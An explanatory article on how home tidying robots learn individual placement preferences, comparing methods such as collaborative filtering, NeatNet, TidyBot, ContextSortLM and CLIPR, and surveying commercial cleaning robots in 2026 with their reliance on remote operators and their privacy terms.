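# How home robots learn a person's tidying preferences, and how they avoid overstepping

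## What a tidying robot must learn about a home

A tidying robot picks up objects lying around a home and puts them where they belong. Roboticists call the general problem rearrangement, and much of the work on it concerns seeing, moving and grasping. A robot that did all of this well would still have to learn where a given household keeps its scissors, which things people there want left alone, and which uncertain cases to ask about. People seldom write this down, so tidying is a small case of value learning, the problem of getting a machine to act on preferences that nobody has stated.

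Suppose a robot comes in to tidy a living room that two adults share with a child. A shirt hangs over a chair. A half-finished jigsaw covers most of the coffee table, and a mug next to it could belong to either adult. The child's drawing, done on scrap paper, is on the side table with a carton that looks empty.

A clean shirt goes in a drawer or on a hanger, a worn one goes in the laundry, and one that its owner has laid out for tomorrow should stay where it is. The robot should also leave the jigsaw alone, even though its several hundred loose pieces look like the worst mess in the room. The robot may know that mugs belong in the kitchen and still need to know whose mug this is, because the adults may keep separate shelves, or one of them may not want the robot touching their things. The robot could easily mistake the drawing for rubbish, because it is a used sheet with marks all over it.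 The robot can find out whether anything is left in the carton by lifting it or looking inside, but it can't find out that way whether somebody wants to keep the carton, because that depends on the person.

### The task in formal terms

Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, give a definition precise enough to test robots against. A home has a fixed set of surfaces, meaning any shelf, drawer, box or table on or in which an object can be put. An arrangement is a set of pairs (x, s), each of which records that object x lies on surface s. The living room's arrangement is:

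{(shirt, chair), (jigsaw, coffee table), (mug, coffee table), (drawing, side table), (carton, side table)}

Objects have labels in ordinary language and aren't limited to a fixed list, so the robot can encounter ones it has never seen. Each home has its own fixed set of surfaces.

The robot starts with the current scene, P, which is the arrangement of whatever is already in place and may be empty. It has a set U of objects that still need a place. It may also have past arrangements, earlier examples of how this user placed objects; some methods use none of these, some use exactly one, and others take as many as they can get. The robot must choose a surface f(x) for every object x in U, and the result is

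G = P ∪ {(x, f(x)) : x in U},

where G should match the goal arrangement, the one this user would have made. The whole difficulty sits in f. Past arrangements are evidence about it, because they record what the person did before. The current scene is evidence of another sort: if the tins already stand on the lower pantry shelf, new tins should probably join them.

The robot has to infer G from the user's habits because there is no list to look up, and those habits can be inconsistent. Ramachandruni and Chernova describe a user who puts a jar of peanut butter on different shelves at different times but ultimately wants it at the bottom left beside the bread, because the sandwich things belong together. A robot that only recorded which shelf the jar had been on would miss this preference, though one that tracked which items were near the jar might learn it.

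The definition assumes that the robot is given U, the list of things to put away. Nobody has made such a list for the five objects in the illustration, and for the jigsaw the only question that matters is whether it should be put away at all. The notation also leaves out who owns each object and what the robot is permitted to do with it. If the bin were added as another surface, throwing out the drawing would count as the same kind of move as shelving the mug. The paper set out to study placement, so these omissions are not faults in it, but a robot could score perfectly on the formal task and still move or throw out things it should have left alone.

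### Why common sense does not settle it

Suppose a robot has five objects to put away, and the living room and nearby rooms have eight places to put them. There are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible arrangements, and almost all of them are unreasonable. The robot can use general knowledge about homes to rule out arrangements that put a mug in the sock drawer or a shirt in the fridge. This leaves a much smaller set of arrangements, each of which would suit somebody.

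Two projects from 2022 show the limits of general knowledge about where things belong. Housekeep, a dataset for tidying virtual households by common sense, leaves out users' own preferences, as Ramachandruni and Chernova point out. TIDEE, a system for tidying unfamiliar rooms, works out plausible places for objects, but it memorises a single user's preferences during training and must be retrained to adopt another user's. A company selling such a robot would have to retrain it for each customer or have it follow the same person's preferences in every home.

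Ramachandruni and Chernova tested how much people differ in arranging household objects. They hired online workers to arrange objects in pictured storage spaces such as pantries, fridges and dressers, and collected 432 arrangements from 72 people. For one fridge, they compared five of these people with two invented users who followed written rules like those earlier researchers had used to generate test data ("Put produce on the middle shelf"). They measured how similar arrangements were by how closely related the words for the objects were. A real person's arrangements resembled one another less than a rule-follower's did, and the degree of resemblance varied more from one real person to another. So a robot has to learn how strictly a person organizes as well as where they put things. The result is plausible, but one fridge is limited evidence about households in general.

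Tidying preferences also depend on the furniture. When the shelves were all alike, people cared more about which objects were kept together than about which shelf held them. Someone might insist on grouping all the mugs but not mind whether they were on the left or the right. When a unit combined shelves, drawers and tabletops, people assigned particular objects to particular surfaces. The same person can therefore be fussy about where things go in a dresser but not in a cupboard.

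Ramachandruni and Chernova reject the idea of asking users to explain all this beforehand because it would burden them. Users would have to give detailed instructions again for each new object and each new home.

Much of the recent work therefore takes general knowledge from a language model and adds a little evidence about the individual. A language model is an AI model trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, and it learns a good deal from that text about where people keep things such as milk and socks. The robot's software describes the past arrangements in text, and the model condenses them into a placement rule, a general statement such as "light clothes go in the drawer", which it then applies to new objects. The model works only from the words it gets, so if the software that labels objects writes "used paper" for a child's drawing, the model can't tell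 that a child made it. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it may notice the crayon, though a photograph is no better than a label at showing whose mug it is. Methods that work from images can also give exact coordinates for an object, while most methods that work from labels just name a surface. But image-based methods have tended to be narrower. The vision-language system that Ramachandruni and Chernova discuss, for example, can handle unfamiliar objects but only arranges tabletops.

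### Overstepping, and asking too much

If the robot puts the shirt in the wrong drawer, somebody opens a second drawer and finds it. That is an ordinary mistake. Overstepping is the robot doing something it should not have done at all, and it takes three forms:

- *Handling what is off-limits.* An off-limits item is an object the robot may not handle, or may handle only with someone's permission. If one of the adults has told the robot to keep away from their things and the mug is theirs, picking it up is overstepping even if it ends up on the correct shelf.
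- *Moving what should have stayed.* The robot sweeps the jigsaw into its box and leaves a beautifully clear table.
- *Discarding what was wanted.* The drawing goes out with the recycling, or the carton does, with something still in it.

A single action can be more than one of these. They differ a good deal in how hard they are to undo and in how easily a tester can catch them. The jigsaw's owners can redo it over some evenings, but the drawing can't be replaced and may be gone before anyone misses it. If a robot picks up an off-limits item, such as a private letter, and puts it back exactly where it lay, it produces a G identical to P, so any score that compares only the final positions of objects will be perfect.

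A useful robot has to act on some guesses and hold back on others, so it needs some idea of how likely each guess is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. If it asked before touching anything, it would avoid overstepping but save no work. In the living room it would have to ask at least five questions, and the person could have carried the mug to the kitchen in the time it took to answer them. If it instead left every doubtful object where it was, an option called abstention, the room would stay untidy in just the places where the owner wanted help.

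### What home robots do in late 2026

The robots that households can hire or buy at the end of 2026 leave much of this judgement to a person on a video link. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, is the best-documented example. It opened an invitation-only cleaning service to the public in late July 2026, charging $30 for an hour with one humanoid robot, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026). By November the price had risen to $60 for a weekly visit from two robots, or $100 for a single visit. The company had eight humanoids in August, most of them used for development, and had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November.

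Tau's advertised tasks include clearing clutter, vacuuming, wiping up spills and emptying the trash. A trained remote operator controls the robot jointly with an AI system and watches through cameras on its head and wrists. In August, CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* quoted Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, as saying that the robot "doesn't know where to vacuum" and that mostly humans direct it. Three months later, his cofounder, Cornelia Weinzierl, told MIT Technology Review that the robot could vacuum and mop without human help. For making beds and folding laundry, a pilot still had to perform the motions, which sensors relayed to the robot to copy.

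Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises what happened when a reporter for that magazine booked the service without at first identifying as a journalist. On the first visit the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better. The robot was thorough, but it was slow, left taps dripping and knocked things over. These handling failures give little evidence about whether a Tau robot would have left the jigsaw alone, and because a person was steering, that choice would mainly have reflected the person's judgement.

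Tau's robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in at booking, and the customer can exclude any other room, area or object. The operator gets these instructions before the visit and is responsible for following them. They cover whatever the customer thinks of in advance, which probably includes the jigsaw but not the scrap paper. Tau has disabled the robots' microphones, so the operator can speak through the robot but cannot hear the customer. If the operator asked about the carton during the visit, the customer would have to answer by gesture or some other channel.

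The cameras raise a privacy worry that the three forms of overstepping leave out, because those all involve moving things. Tau trains its models on the footage with faces unblurred, and keeps it indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. Even then, it cannot remove a visit from a model it has already trained. Its terms also give it a perpetual, worldwide licence to the footage, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), the reporter put away the mail and taped printer paper over photos showing the reporter's face before the robots arrived. The reporter also kept them out of the bedroom, the bathroom and the laundry hamper. Once the apartment was clean, the reporter wondered whether these precautions had been paranoid.

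Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that the science needs another decade before robots can do household work such as cleaning effectively. Physical skill is still a large part of the obstacle. In December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest things robots were learning to do. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University observes that no robot system can yet reliably do all of the laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing. Fung would judge household robots by whether they can deal with an unfamiliar object, recover from their own mistakes and work for long without help. Those are sensible tests of competence, but a robot could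 pass them all and still fold a shirt that its owner had laid out to wear.

Other companies are at a similar stage. Gatsby, also in San Francisco, made its first paid house call on 14 May 2026 and charges $150, according to Gadget Review's *Gatsby’s Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call*. The Norwegian-founded company 1X sells a humanoid called Neo for $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset was still controlling it in October, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian magazine Компьютерра. In China, GigaAI had put its first 100 SeeLight S1 robots into household trials by June. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, describe one that served breakfast in a model apartment in under eight minutes, and cite an expert who thought the robots could get better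 at understanding people's various needs.

The product closest to the living room in the illustration is Isaac 1, a $7,999 wheeled robot from the start-up Weave Robotics, which announced first deliveries for autumn 2026. In the company's demonstration, described in *54000 元，买一个会叠衣服的机器人，值吗？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the robot patrols the living room, spots toys and odds and ends on the floor or the sofa, and sorts them into storage baskets. When it gets stuck, for instance on a difficult garment, a remote worker takes over for five to ten seconds. Sorting toys into a basket would be acceptable in nearly any home, so the robot can follow that rule without learning anybody's habits, but the same rule would put a stray jigsaw piece in with the building blocks.

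## Predicting where a new object goes from a few examples

A robot can put all toys in one basket, but to put away a shirt or a jar of honey, it has to work from a few examples of where this particular person has put things. Formally, it must predict f(x), the place where the person would put object x, and x may not appear in any past arrangement.

A few examples are never enough to determine where a new object goes, so each method adds another source of information. The oldest methods use data from other people's homes. TidyBot and its successors use what a language model has learned from text, and a 2026 system also has users explain their preferences in conversation. The kinds of mistakes a method makes depend largely on which source it uses.

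### Borrowing from other people's homes

Online shops use collaborative filtering to guess what a customer will like from the choices of customers with similar records. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015) applied it to toys and groceries in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*. Because shelves differ from home to home, they predicted whether a person would keep two objects together rather than which shelf an object would go on. Their table has a row for each pair of objects and a column for each person. A cell holds 1 if the person keeps the pair on the same shelf and 0 if on different shelves. Most cells are empty because nobody rates every pair.

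Suppose Caro's robot has seen that Caro keeps the tea with the sugar but stores the pasta and the rice apart. The robot is now holding a jar of honey and can see the coffee on a shelf.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Caro |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea and sugar | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| pasta and rice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| coffee and honey | 1 | 0 | ? |

Averaging Ana and Ben gives 0.5 for the missing cell, which is no help. But the two differ in a consistent way: Ana seems to group things that people use together, and Ben things of the same kind. Caro's known answers match Ana's, so the robot should predict 1. The method finds such patterns without anybody naming them. Its prediction is

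rating = μ + b(pair) + b(person) + s(pair) · t(person).

Here μ is the average of all known ratings. The term b(pair) is high for pairs that most people keep together, such as salt and pepper, and low for pairs that few people do, such as candy and vinegar. The term b(person) measures how readily this person groups things in general. The terms s and t are short lists of numbers, one for the pair and one for the person. The program multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. It chooses all these values to keep the squared errors on the known ratings small, with a penalty on large values to avoid fitting noise.

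In the table, μ is 4/8 = 0.5, and one number per list is enough. If both b terms are zero, s is 0.5 for tea and sugar, −0.5 for pasta and rice, and 0.5 for coffee and honey, and t is 1 for Ana and Caro and −1 for Ben, the formula reproduces all eight known cells and gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 for the missing one. The penalty would pull a real fit slightly below that. Abdo and colleagues used three numbers per list, because longer lists fitted the known ratings better but predicted the unknown ones worse. In their grocery data, coffee and honey did end up close to tea and sugar, and pasta and tomato sauce ended up close to pancakes and maple syrup.

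The robot still has to assign objects to shelves using the predicted ratings for pairs, which can conflict. Someone may want pasta with rice and pasta with tomato sauce, but not rice with tomato sauce. The program therefore links every pair of objects with a strength equal to their predicted rating, then splits the network into groups where the links are weakest overall. If there are more groups than shelves, it merges some of them.

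For a new user, the robot can keep the pair values fixed and compute only that person's b and t from what it sees on their shelves. This took 10 to 20 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with about four seconds to relearn the whole table. In one demonstration, the researchers moved the coffee from the tea's shelf to the flour's, and the program then separated the cake mix from the sugar. For an object that nobody has rated, the program uses the category trees of online shops. Salt is near pepper in these trees, so whether the user keeps pepper with coffee is evidence of whether they would keep salt with coffee. This failed for bread and candy because the trees didn't link either one to anything that users had rated.

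Abdo and colleagues trained the model on 37,597 ratings from 1,284 people. They then had 15 other people arrange 17 groceries on up to six shelves, removed some of the objects, and had the model put them back. It misplaced 19% when one object was missing and 41% when ten were. Predicting from everyone's average ratings misplaced 36% and 54%. With twelve objects missing, the average did better, because five groceries were too few to infer a person's preferences from. The researchers also gave the task to 15 people who did not know whose shelves they were completing. These people misplaced 7% of objects when they had two to place, and between 24% and 34% when they had four or more. So some of the model's errors probably occurred because the shelves didn't contain enough information, even for a person. A real robot that fetched two objects at a time, with 15 already in place, chose the right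 shelf for 82% of them.

Pairs can show what an object belongs with, but not that a mug belongs in the living room. In *Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks*, Iyer, Pal and colleagues (2023) instead used people's ratings of an object in a given room on a given surface. For one of their two sample users, the best place for a mug was a kitchen counter or the sink, and for the other it was a living-room table or shelf. Their robot moved the mug to suit each user. It also moved any object whose current spot was not among the ten most likely places for it according to the ratings. They demonstrated this on a few episodes and did not measure how often the predictions suited users.

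### Compressing a person's habits into a few numbers

Neither version can set a table, because that requires a position in centimetres for each object. *My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) presents NeatNet, a neural network that predicts these positions. Its encoder receives a scene that the user has arranged. It represents each object by its coordinates and a word embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. It then compares every object with every other and summarises the scene as a short preference vector u. If the user has arranged several scenes, the network averages their vectors. The decoder takes u and a list of objects and predicts a position for each one.

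Kapelyukh and Johns trained the halves together on other people's scenes. The training minimises

(predicted positions − true positions)² + β × (distance of u's distribution from a standard bell curve).

The second term, weighted by β, keeps the vectors of different users in one compact region, so that nearby vectors represent similar tastes. Because u is too short to store every position, the network can only reduce its error by using u to encode factors that affect the positions of many objects at once. When the researchers plotted the vectors for a dining table, left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters, even though the network had received no handedness labels. The researchers also hid some objects at random during training so that the network learned to place objects missing from a user's example.

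Seventy-five people created scenes by dragging objects around in a web simulator for about five minutes each. Scenes from 67 of them were used for training. The other eight people were used for testing, and they scored the results from 0 (completely untidy) to 10.

| Test | NeatNet | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a scene the user had arranged | 8.76 | 8.51 (copy the user's own example) |
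| Place one object missing from the user's example | 2.58 cm off | 10.40 cm off (average position among training users) |
| Place an object absent from all training scenes | 8.63 | 6.01 (weighted average position of the three most similar objects) |
| Arrange a scene the user had not arranged | 9.65 | 6.94 (follow the three most similar objects in the user's other scene) |

People slightly preferred NeatNet's arrangement of their table to their own because it straightened out their careless placements. In the second row, personal information helped with the fork. The average position was off by 15 cm, probably because it blends left-handed and right-handed settings, while NeatNet was off by 1.2 cm. For the plate, the average was marginally better, since nearly everyone puts the plate in the same place. In the third row, one simple method put a laptop under the desk because the object with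 the most similar name, the desktop computer, was there. NeatNet also took account of the monitor, keyboard and mouse.

The 9.65 is weak evidence that NeatNet can predict where someone keeps their scissors from how they arrange their dinner table. Both scenes in that test consisted of coloured shapes to sort into two lines, by colour or by shape, so the network had to carry over only a single either-or choice. Eight people judged the outcome. NeatNet also depends on the furniture it trained with. Ramachandruni and Chernova could test it only on storage units that other people had arranged in its training data, and found that it did poorly there because each unit came with few examples.

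### Turning examples into a rule

Language models removed the need for other people's arrangements. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, had a user type a few placements, had a language model condense them into a placement rule, and then had the same model apply the rule. Their running example goes like this:

1. The user gives four placements. The yellow shirt and the white socks go in the drawer, and the dark purple shirt and the black shirt go in the closet.
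2. The software writes these out as lines of computer code, each a command to pick up an object and place it on a surface. It ends with an unfinished comment labelled as a summary. Language models have read a great deal of code, and a program can easily parse the output.
3. The model completes the comment: light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet.
4. A second prompt contains only this rule, the two surfaces and some new garments. The model assigns the white shirt and the beige shirt to the drawer, and the black socks and the navy socks to the closet.

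The detour through a rule helps. On TidyBot's own benchmark the model placed 91.2% of unseen objects correctly with it and 78.5% without it.

The rule also makes it easier for the robot to recognise objects. The software extracts the nouns from the rule, here light-coloured and dark-coloured clothing, and gives them to an image classifier called CLIP as the only possible labels. The robot drives to the nearest object on the floor, photographs it, uses CLIP to pick a label and follows the rule. On 222 such photographs, CLIP was right 95.5% of the time when it chose among a rule's categories and 52.3% of the time when it chose among the names of all the objects in the tests.

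CLIP always assigns one of the labels it is given, and TidyBot keeps going until the floor is clear. If the only categories are light and dark clothes, CLIP labels a jigsaw on the floor as one or the other, and TidyBot puts it in the drawer or the closet.

The summaries can fail too. Wu and colleagues found that the most common fault was just listing the objects in the examples, which doesn't help with new ones. Another was merging the top drawer and the bottom drawer into "drawers", so the robot couldn't tell which one to use. A summary may also contradict its examples. Wu and colleagues use the same technique to learn how to handle objects, and in their illustration the user wants the yellow and black shirts placed gently and the white socks and the purple shirt tossed. The summary is to place shirts and toss socks, which is wrong for the purple shirt. This may be a slip in the paper, but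 a language model could easily make the same mistake. A robot can easily guard against it by applying each rule to the examples that produced it.

### When two rules fit the same examples

That check does not help when several rules pass it. The four garments in the first example vary in two ways, and sorting them by both shows what the user has left unsaid:

| | Shirts | Socks |
|---|---|---|
| Light | drawer (yellow) | drawer (white) |
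| Dark | closet (purple, black) | no example |

Every example fits both "dark clothes go in the closet and light clothes in the drawer" and "dark shirts go in the closet and everything else in the drawer". Any shirt or pair of light socks would go in the same place under either rule, but black socks would go in the closet under the first and in the drawer under the second.

TidyBot's model produced the first rule, which is shorter. The second is arguably more sensible, because many people keep all their socks in a drawer. When Wu and colleagues had the model place the new garments without writing a rule, it put the black and navy socks in the drawer. They give this as an example of a prediction that is sensible but may not match what the user wants. The four examples don't rule that placement out, though, so the user would have to say whether it is right.

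More examples help only if they show kinds of object that the earlier ones didn't cover. The second dark shirt gave the robot no information about socks, while one pair of dark socks would have decided between the two rules. The number of kinds also grows quickly. If garments differ in five yes-or-no ways (light or dark, shirt or socks, clean or worn, summer or winter, one adult's or the other's), there are 2⁵ = 32 kinds, and TidyBot's benchmark supplies between four and ten examples. For most kinds of object, then, the prediction depends on which rule the language model is most likely to produce, and the robot gets no warning that other rules also fit the examples.

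A designer can reduce the ambiguity by choosing examples that differ from one another. Abdo and colleagues grouped pairs of groceries into clusters that people tend to treat alike, then asked new users about one pair from each cluster. Their predictions from eight answers were as good as those from twelve answers about randomly chosen pairs. A robot can also generate several rules and check where they disagree. APRICOT, a system for organising fridges, asks the user questions to decide between them.

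### Keeping several right answers

Sometimes past arrangements conflict because the person doesn't mind where an object goes. Suppose a user has kept the mugs on the left shelf twice and on the right shelf three times. TidyBot learns from a single arrangement, so its rule would specify whichever shelf it saw. If a robot merged all five arrangements into one description, it might get "mugs go on shelves", which would allow it to spread them across different shelves.

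Ramachandruni and Chernova designed ContextSortLM for users like this. The language model first writes separate placement rules for each past arrangement, much as TidyBot does. Simply joining these rules would give contradictory instructions, so the model then merges them into one structured record that puts grouping first and can list several valid places for the same kind of object. The record for the mugs would keep them together, on either the left or the right shelf.

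The software then uses the current scene to choose between the valid places. It writes the position of each object already on the shelves as a command, as if the robot had just put it there, adds the record, and has the model continue with commands for the unplaced objects. If two mugs are already on the right-hand shelf, the model is likely to put the third there, while if the shelves are empty, either side will do. This resolves much of the inconsistency in people's habits without asking them any questions. In the PARSEC test, which compares predictions with real people's arrangements, ContextSortLM put 59% of objects where the person had, against 44% for a version of TidyBot.

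The record's tolerance is also a weakness, because a coffee mug once left in the fridge by mistake can make the fridge a valid place for mugs. The robot can't tell an easy-going habit from an accident just from where things ended up, though counting how often each place occurs would help. ContextSortLM is also less dependable on crowded shelves, where it made the fewest errors on average of the models tested but its results varied widely. It can rely too much on the record and too little on the current scene, and it sometimes puts dissimilar things together. ConSOR, an earlier model that uses only the current scene, did about as well on crowded shelves as the tested version of TidyBot. Ramachandruni and Chernova therefore suggest a hybrid, in which a language model sifts the past arrangements and a specially trained model settles any conflict with the current scene.

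### Preferences that carry over to other tasks

A robot that learned that a person wants everyday things within easy reach could apply that preference to mugs, towels and phone chargers, while a rule about shirts wouldn't help it in the kitchen. Researchers call such underlying preferences latent preferences, because people act on them without stating them.

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, present CLIPR, a system that tries to learn a user's preferences through conversation. They distinguish correct actions from preferred ones. If someone wants a drink with a sandwich, water, iced tea and coffee are all correct, but the person would choose only one. CLIPR starts with sample requests and the available options, but not the user's preferred choices. A language model looks for a difference between the options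 that the user hasn't mentioned, such as whether they are hot or cold, and asks about it. Once it judges that it has enough information, it writes a numbered list of rules.

Afterwards the user accepts or corrects each decision, and CLIPR tracks its accuracy over successive batches. It reviews whether to ask for more information when a batch's accuracy falls more than α standard deviations below the earlier average, with α usually set to 1.5. If the average were 80% and the standard deviation 8 points, a batch below 68% would trigger a review. The language model may then question the user and propose new rules, but CLIPR adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions the user has judged since the last review. This protects the rules against a careless answer. In a test where a simulated user gave deliberately misleading replies, CLIPR rejected 25 of 33 proposed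 revisions.

Writing preferences as rules can lose detail. Hyk and Saisubramanian print an excerpt in which a user asks for no caffeine after 2 pm, but the resulting rule bans it after lunch. However, the user can read and correct the rules, unlike NeatNet's vector.

The researchers tested whether CLIPR's rules carry over to new situations. Thirty people aged 18 to 30 each talked to CLIPR and two rival systems, then judged decisions in 55 invented situations. Fourteen resembled the situations used for learning. The other 41 changed the objects or the social setting, or took place outside the kitchen, but depended on the same preferences. CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of the familiar situations and 87.3% of the unfamiliar ones, so its rules did carry over. But GATE, a rival that keeps the transcript of the conversation and rereads it for each decision, reached 85.3% on the unfamiliar ones,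 which is not a reliable difference. CLIPR clearly beat GATE only in the familiar situations, where GATE scored 69.5%. The conversation may therefore matter more than the rules for handling unfamiliar situations.

In the second test, one language model used rules that another had written. Many of these rules worked as well as the ones the model wrote itself, and some worked better, though this varied with the task and the pair of models. In principle, a household could keep its list of rules when it replaced its robot.

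The evidence on tidying itself is thinner. Hyk and Saisubramanian adapted Housekeep, a dataset of common-sense tidying, so that each object had eight possible places and one preferred one. CLIPR picked the preferred place 47.8% of the time and TidyBot 35.5%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. TidyBot had only a few solved examples to learn from, while CLIPR could ask questions and receive corrections, so the gap does not show which makes better use of the same information. The researchers also built the test's user profile from the place that annotators most often accepted for each type of object, rather than from one person's preferences. These combined choices may not follow a general rule, which might be one reason every method did poorly. CLIPR also assumes that preferences stay the same over time, and nobody has yet run it on a physical robot.

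### Why people put things where they do

If robots are to learn underlying preferences, it helps to know what these usually are. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, drew four candidates from psychology and robotics:

- *Spatial practicality:* the object fits there, given the layout of the room.
- *Habitual convenience:* the things a person uses most are the easiest to reach.
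- *Semantic coherence:* things that serve the same task or purpose stay together.
- *Commonsense appropriateness:* the object is where most people would expect to find it.

In the study, 63 people dragged objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. In each room, they arranged one set of objects from scratch and rearranged another that was already in place. After each task, they rated their satisfaction from 0 to 100 and said how far they agreed with twelve statements, three for each of the four reasons, without learning what the reasons were. One statement was about whether they had considered how often they used each item.

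The answers fell into four groups that broadly matched the four reasons (spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence and common sense) and accounted for 61% of the variation. The groups overlapped, as one would expect, since someone who keeps mugs by the kettle can call it convenient or a sensible use of the space. Participants gave the most weight to spatial practicality and habitual convenience. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on semantic coherence or spatial practicality had about three times the odds of being in a higher satisfaction group, and the same increase in habitual convenience roughly doubled the odds. The study found no reliable link between common sense and satisfaction. Fashae and colleagues suggest that people use common sense to rule out odd places and the other reasons to choose among the rest.

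People also explained their choices in their own words, and 21% to 32% of these comments mentioned something the four reasons don't cover, such as looks or other people's wishes. One participant kept the kitchen island clear because of a toddler. These are self-reports about pictured rooms, so they show how people justify a placement, which may differ from why they chose it.

The participants' layouts differed a great deal. The researchers compared each pair of people by dividing the number of placements they shared by the total number of distinct placements the two had made. The average was 0.27, which is equivalent to two people agreeing on about four of ten objects. It was 0.33 for kitchens, or about five in ten, and 0.22 for living rooms, or between three and four in ten.

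A few examples can show where someone puts things without showing why. Suppose two people both keep their mugs by the kettle, one because they use them every morning and the other because mugs go with hot drinks. A robot that has watched either of them will have the same data. When a decorative mug arrives that nobody will drink from often, the first person would put it at the back of a cupboard, while the second might still want it by the kettle. Rules like TidyBot's tend to miss the first person's reason, because the word "mug" doesn't indicate how often anyone uses it. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, 86 of the 96 scenarios involve sorting by category, and none of the listed sorting criteria concerns frequency of use or ease of reach. To learn such preferences, a robot would have to observe people using their things, or ask.

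Fashae and colleagues also built a planner based on these reasons. It scores an arrangement from 0 to 1 on each reason, weights each score according to the person's questionnaire answers, and searches for the arrangement with the highest total. For habitual convenience, the score drops by the square of the gap between how often the person uses an object and how accessible its place is. Putting a constantly used kettle (1.0) in an awkward cupboard (0.2) lowers the score by 0.64, while putting a rarely used fondue set (0.2) there doesn't lower it.

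The paper reports results for four people with ten objects each. The planner matched 90% and 80% of placements for the two kitchens, and 60% and 40% for the two living rooms. The 40% result was for someone who had weighted all four reasons equally, which gave the search little guidance. Some errors were ones no person would make, such as putting a throw pillow in a decorative bowl in both living rooms. The planner also used the other participants' layouts. The paper does not report how the planner performs for one person when guided by another person's weights, so it is hard to tell how much the weights contributed and how much the layouts did.

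### Choosing a method

Which method suits a product depends mainly on what its maker can collect.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | Ratings from several hundred people and a look at this user's shelves | Groups of objects that belong together | Many customers own much the same things |
| NeatNet | Many people's arrangements of the same furniture, and at least one of this user's | Exact positions | Setting tables and desks |
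| TidyBot | Four to ten typed placements | A readable rule and one surface per object | The first day in a new home, with a user of strict habits |
| ContextSortLM | Several past arrangements and the current scene | One surface per object, chosen from several valid ones | Shelves are partly full and the user is flexible |
| CLIPR | A conversation, then verdicts on the robot's decisions | Readable rules for choosing among options | Preferences must follow the user to other tasks or to another robot |

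A robot could start with a few typed placements, as TidyBot does, and switch to ContextSortLM's approach once it has recorded several arrangements. This switch would take little work, because both use an ordinary language model without further training. Switching from either to NeatNet would mean collecting arrangements from dozens of other households with the same furniture, which is hard to justify unless the task requires exact positions.

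## How well the predictions match real people

TidyBot placed 91.2% of unseen objects correctly on its own benchmark, but a version of it scored 44% on PARSEC, which uses real people's arrangements. Both figures are placement accuracy, the share of objects the robot assigns to the surface named in an answer key. A placement score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where its answer key came from.

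### What TidyBot's 91.2% measures

Wu and colleagues wrote 96 text scenarios, 24 each for living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five places to put objects, with two example placements and two test objects for each place. There are 672 test objects in total, and scenarios average 3.5 places, so random guessing would be right about 30% of the time. Without examples, the language model had to rely on common sense and scored 45.6%. The examples doubled its score, which is good evidence that TidyBot picks up the preference in each scenario.

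These preferences are simple enough, though, that a short written rule gives the right answer in nearly every case in the benchmark. When a person wrote the placement rule and the language model only applied it, accuracy rose to 97.5%. The result also depended on the language model. Google's PaLM and an older version of GPT-3 each scored 75.7% with the same method.

Wu and colleagues also asked 40 people from their own institutions to compare TidyBot's placements with those of a simpler method, which put each object where the example object with the most similar name had gone. Participants saw a scenario's examples and chose the set of placements that better fitted those examples. They preferred TidyBot's placements 46.9% of the time and the simpler method's 19.1%, and called the rest ties. In 82.2% of their answers, they favoured whichever set was closer to the answer key. The key therefore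 seems to follow from the examples, but participants were judging an invented person's preferences and never said where they would keep the objects themselves.

On the physical robot, the figure was 85.0%. The researchers ran eight set-ups three times each, with ten objects on the floor, for 240 objects in all. The overhead camera located 92.5% of them. Of the located objects, the robot correctly identified 95.5% and physically handled 96.2% without failure, and the language model made no mistakes in choosing a place for the category it was given. Multiplying the stages gives

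0.925 × 0.955 × 1.00 × 0.962 ≈ 0.850.

All of the robot's failures came from seeing or handling objects. The researchers had typed in the preferences and entered each container's location by hand, so the 85.0% measures how well the robot carried out preferences that were already clear.

### PARSEC's real arrangements

Ramachandruni and Chernova built PARSEC in 2025 from 432 arrangements they collected online. They hired 75 workers and dropped three who failed attention checks. Each of the remaining 72 saw one storage unit and arranged six sets of objects in it, one set at a time, leaving out anything they thought didn't belong there. The 15 units were pantries, bathroom cabinets, bedroom dressers, fridges and display shelves, and the sets drew on 93 kinds of household object.

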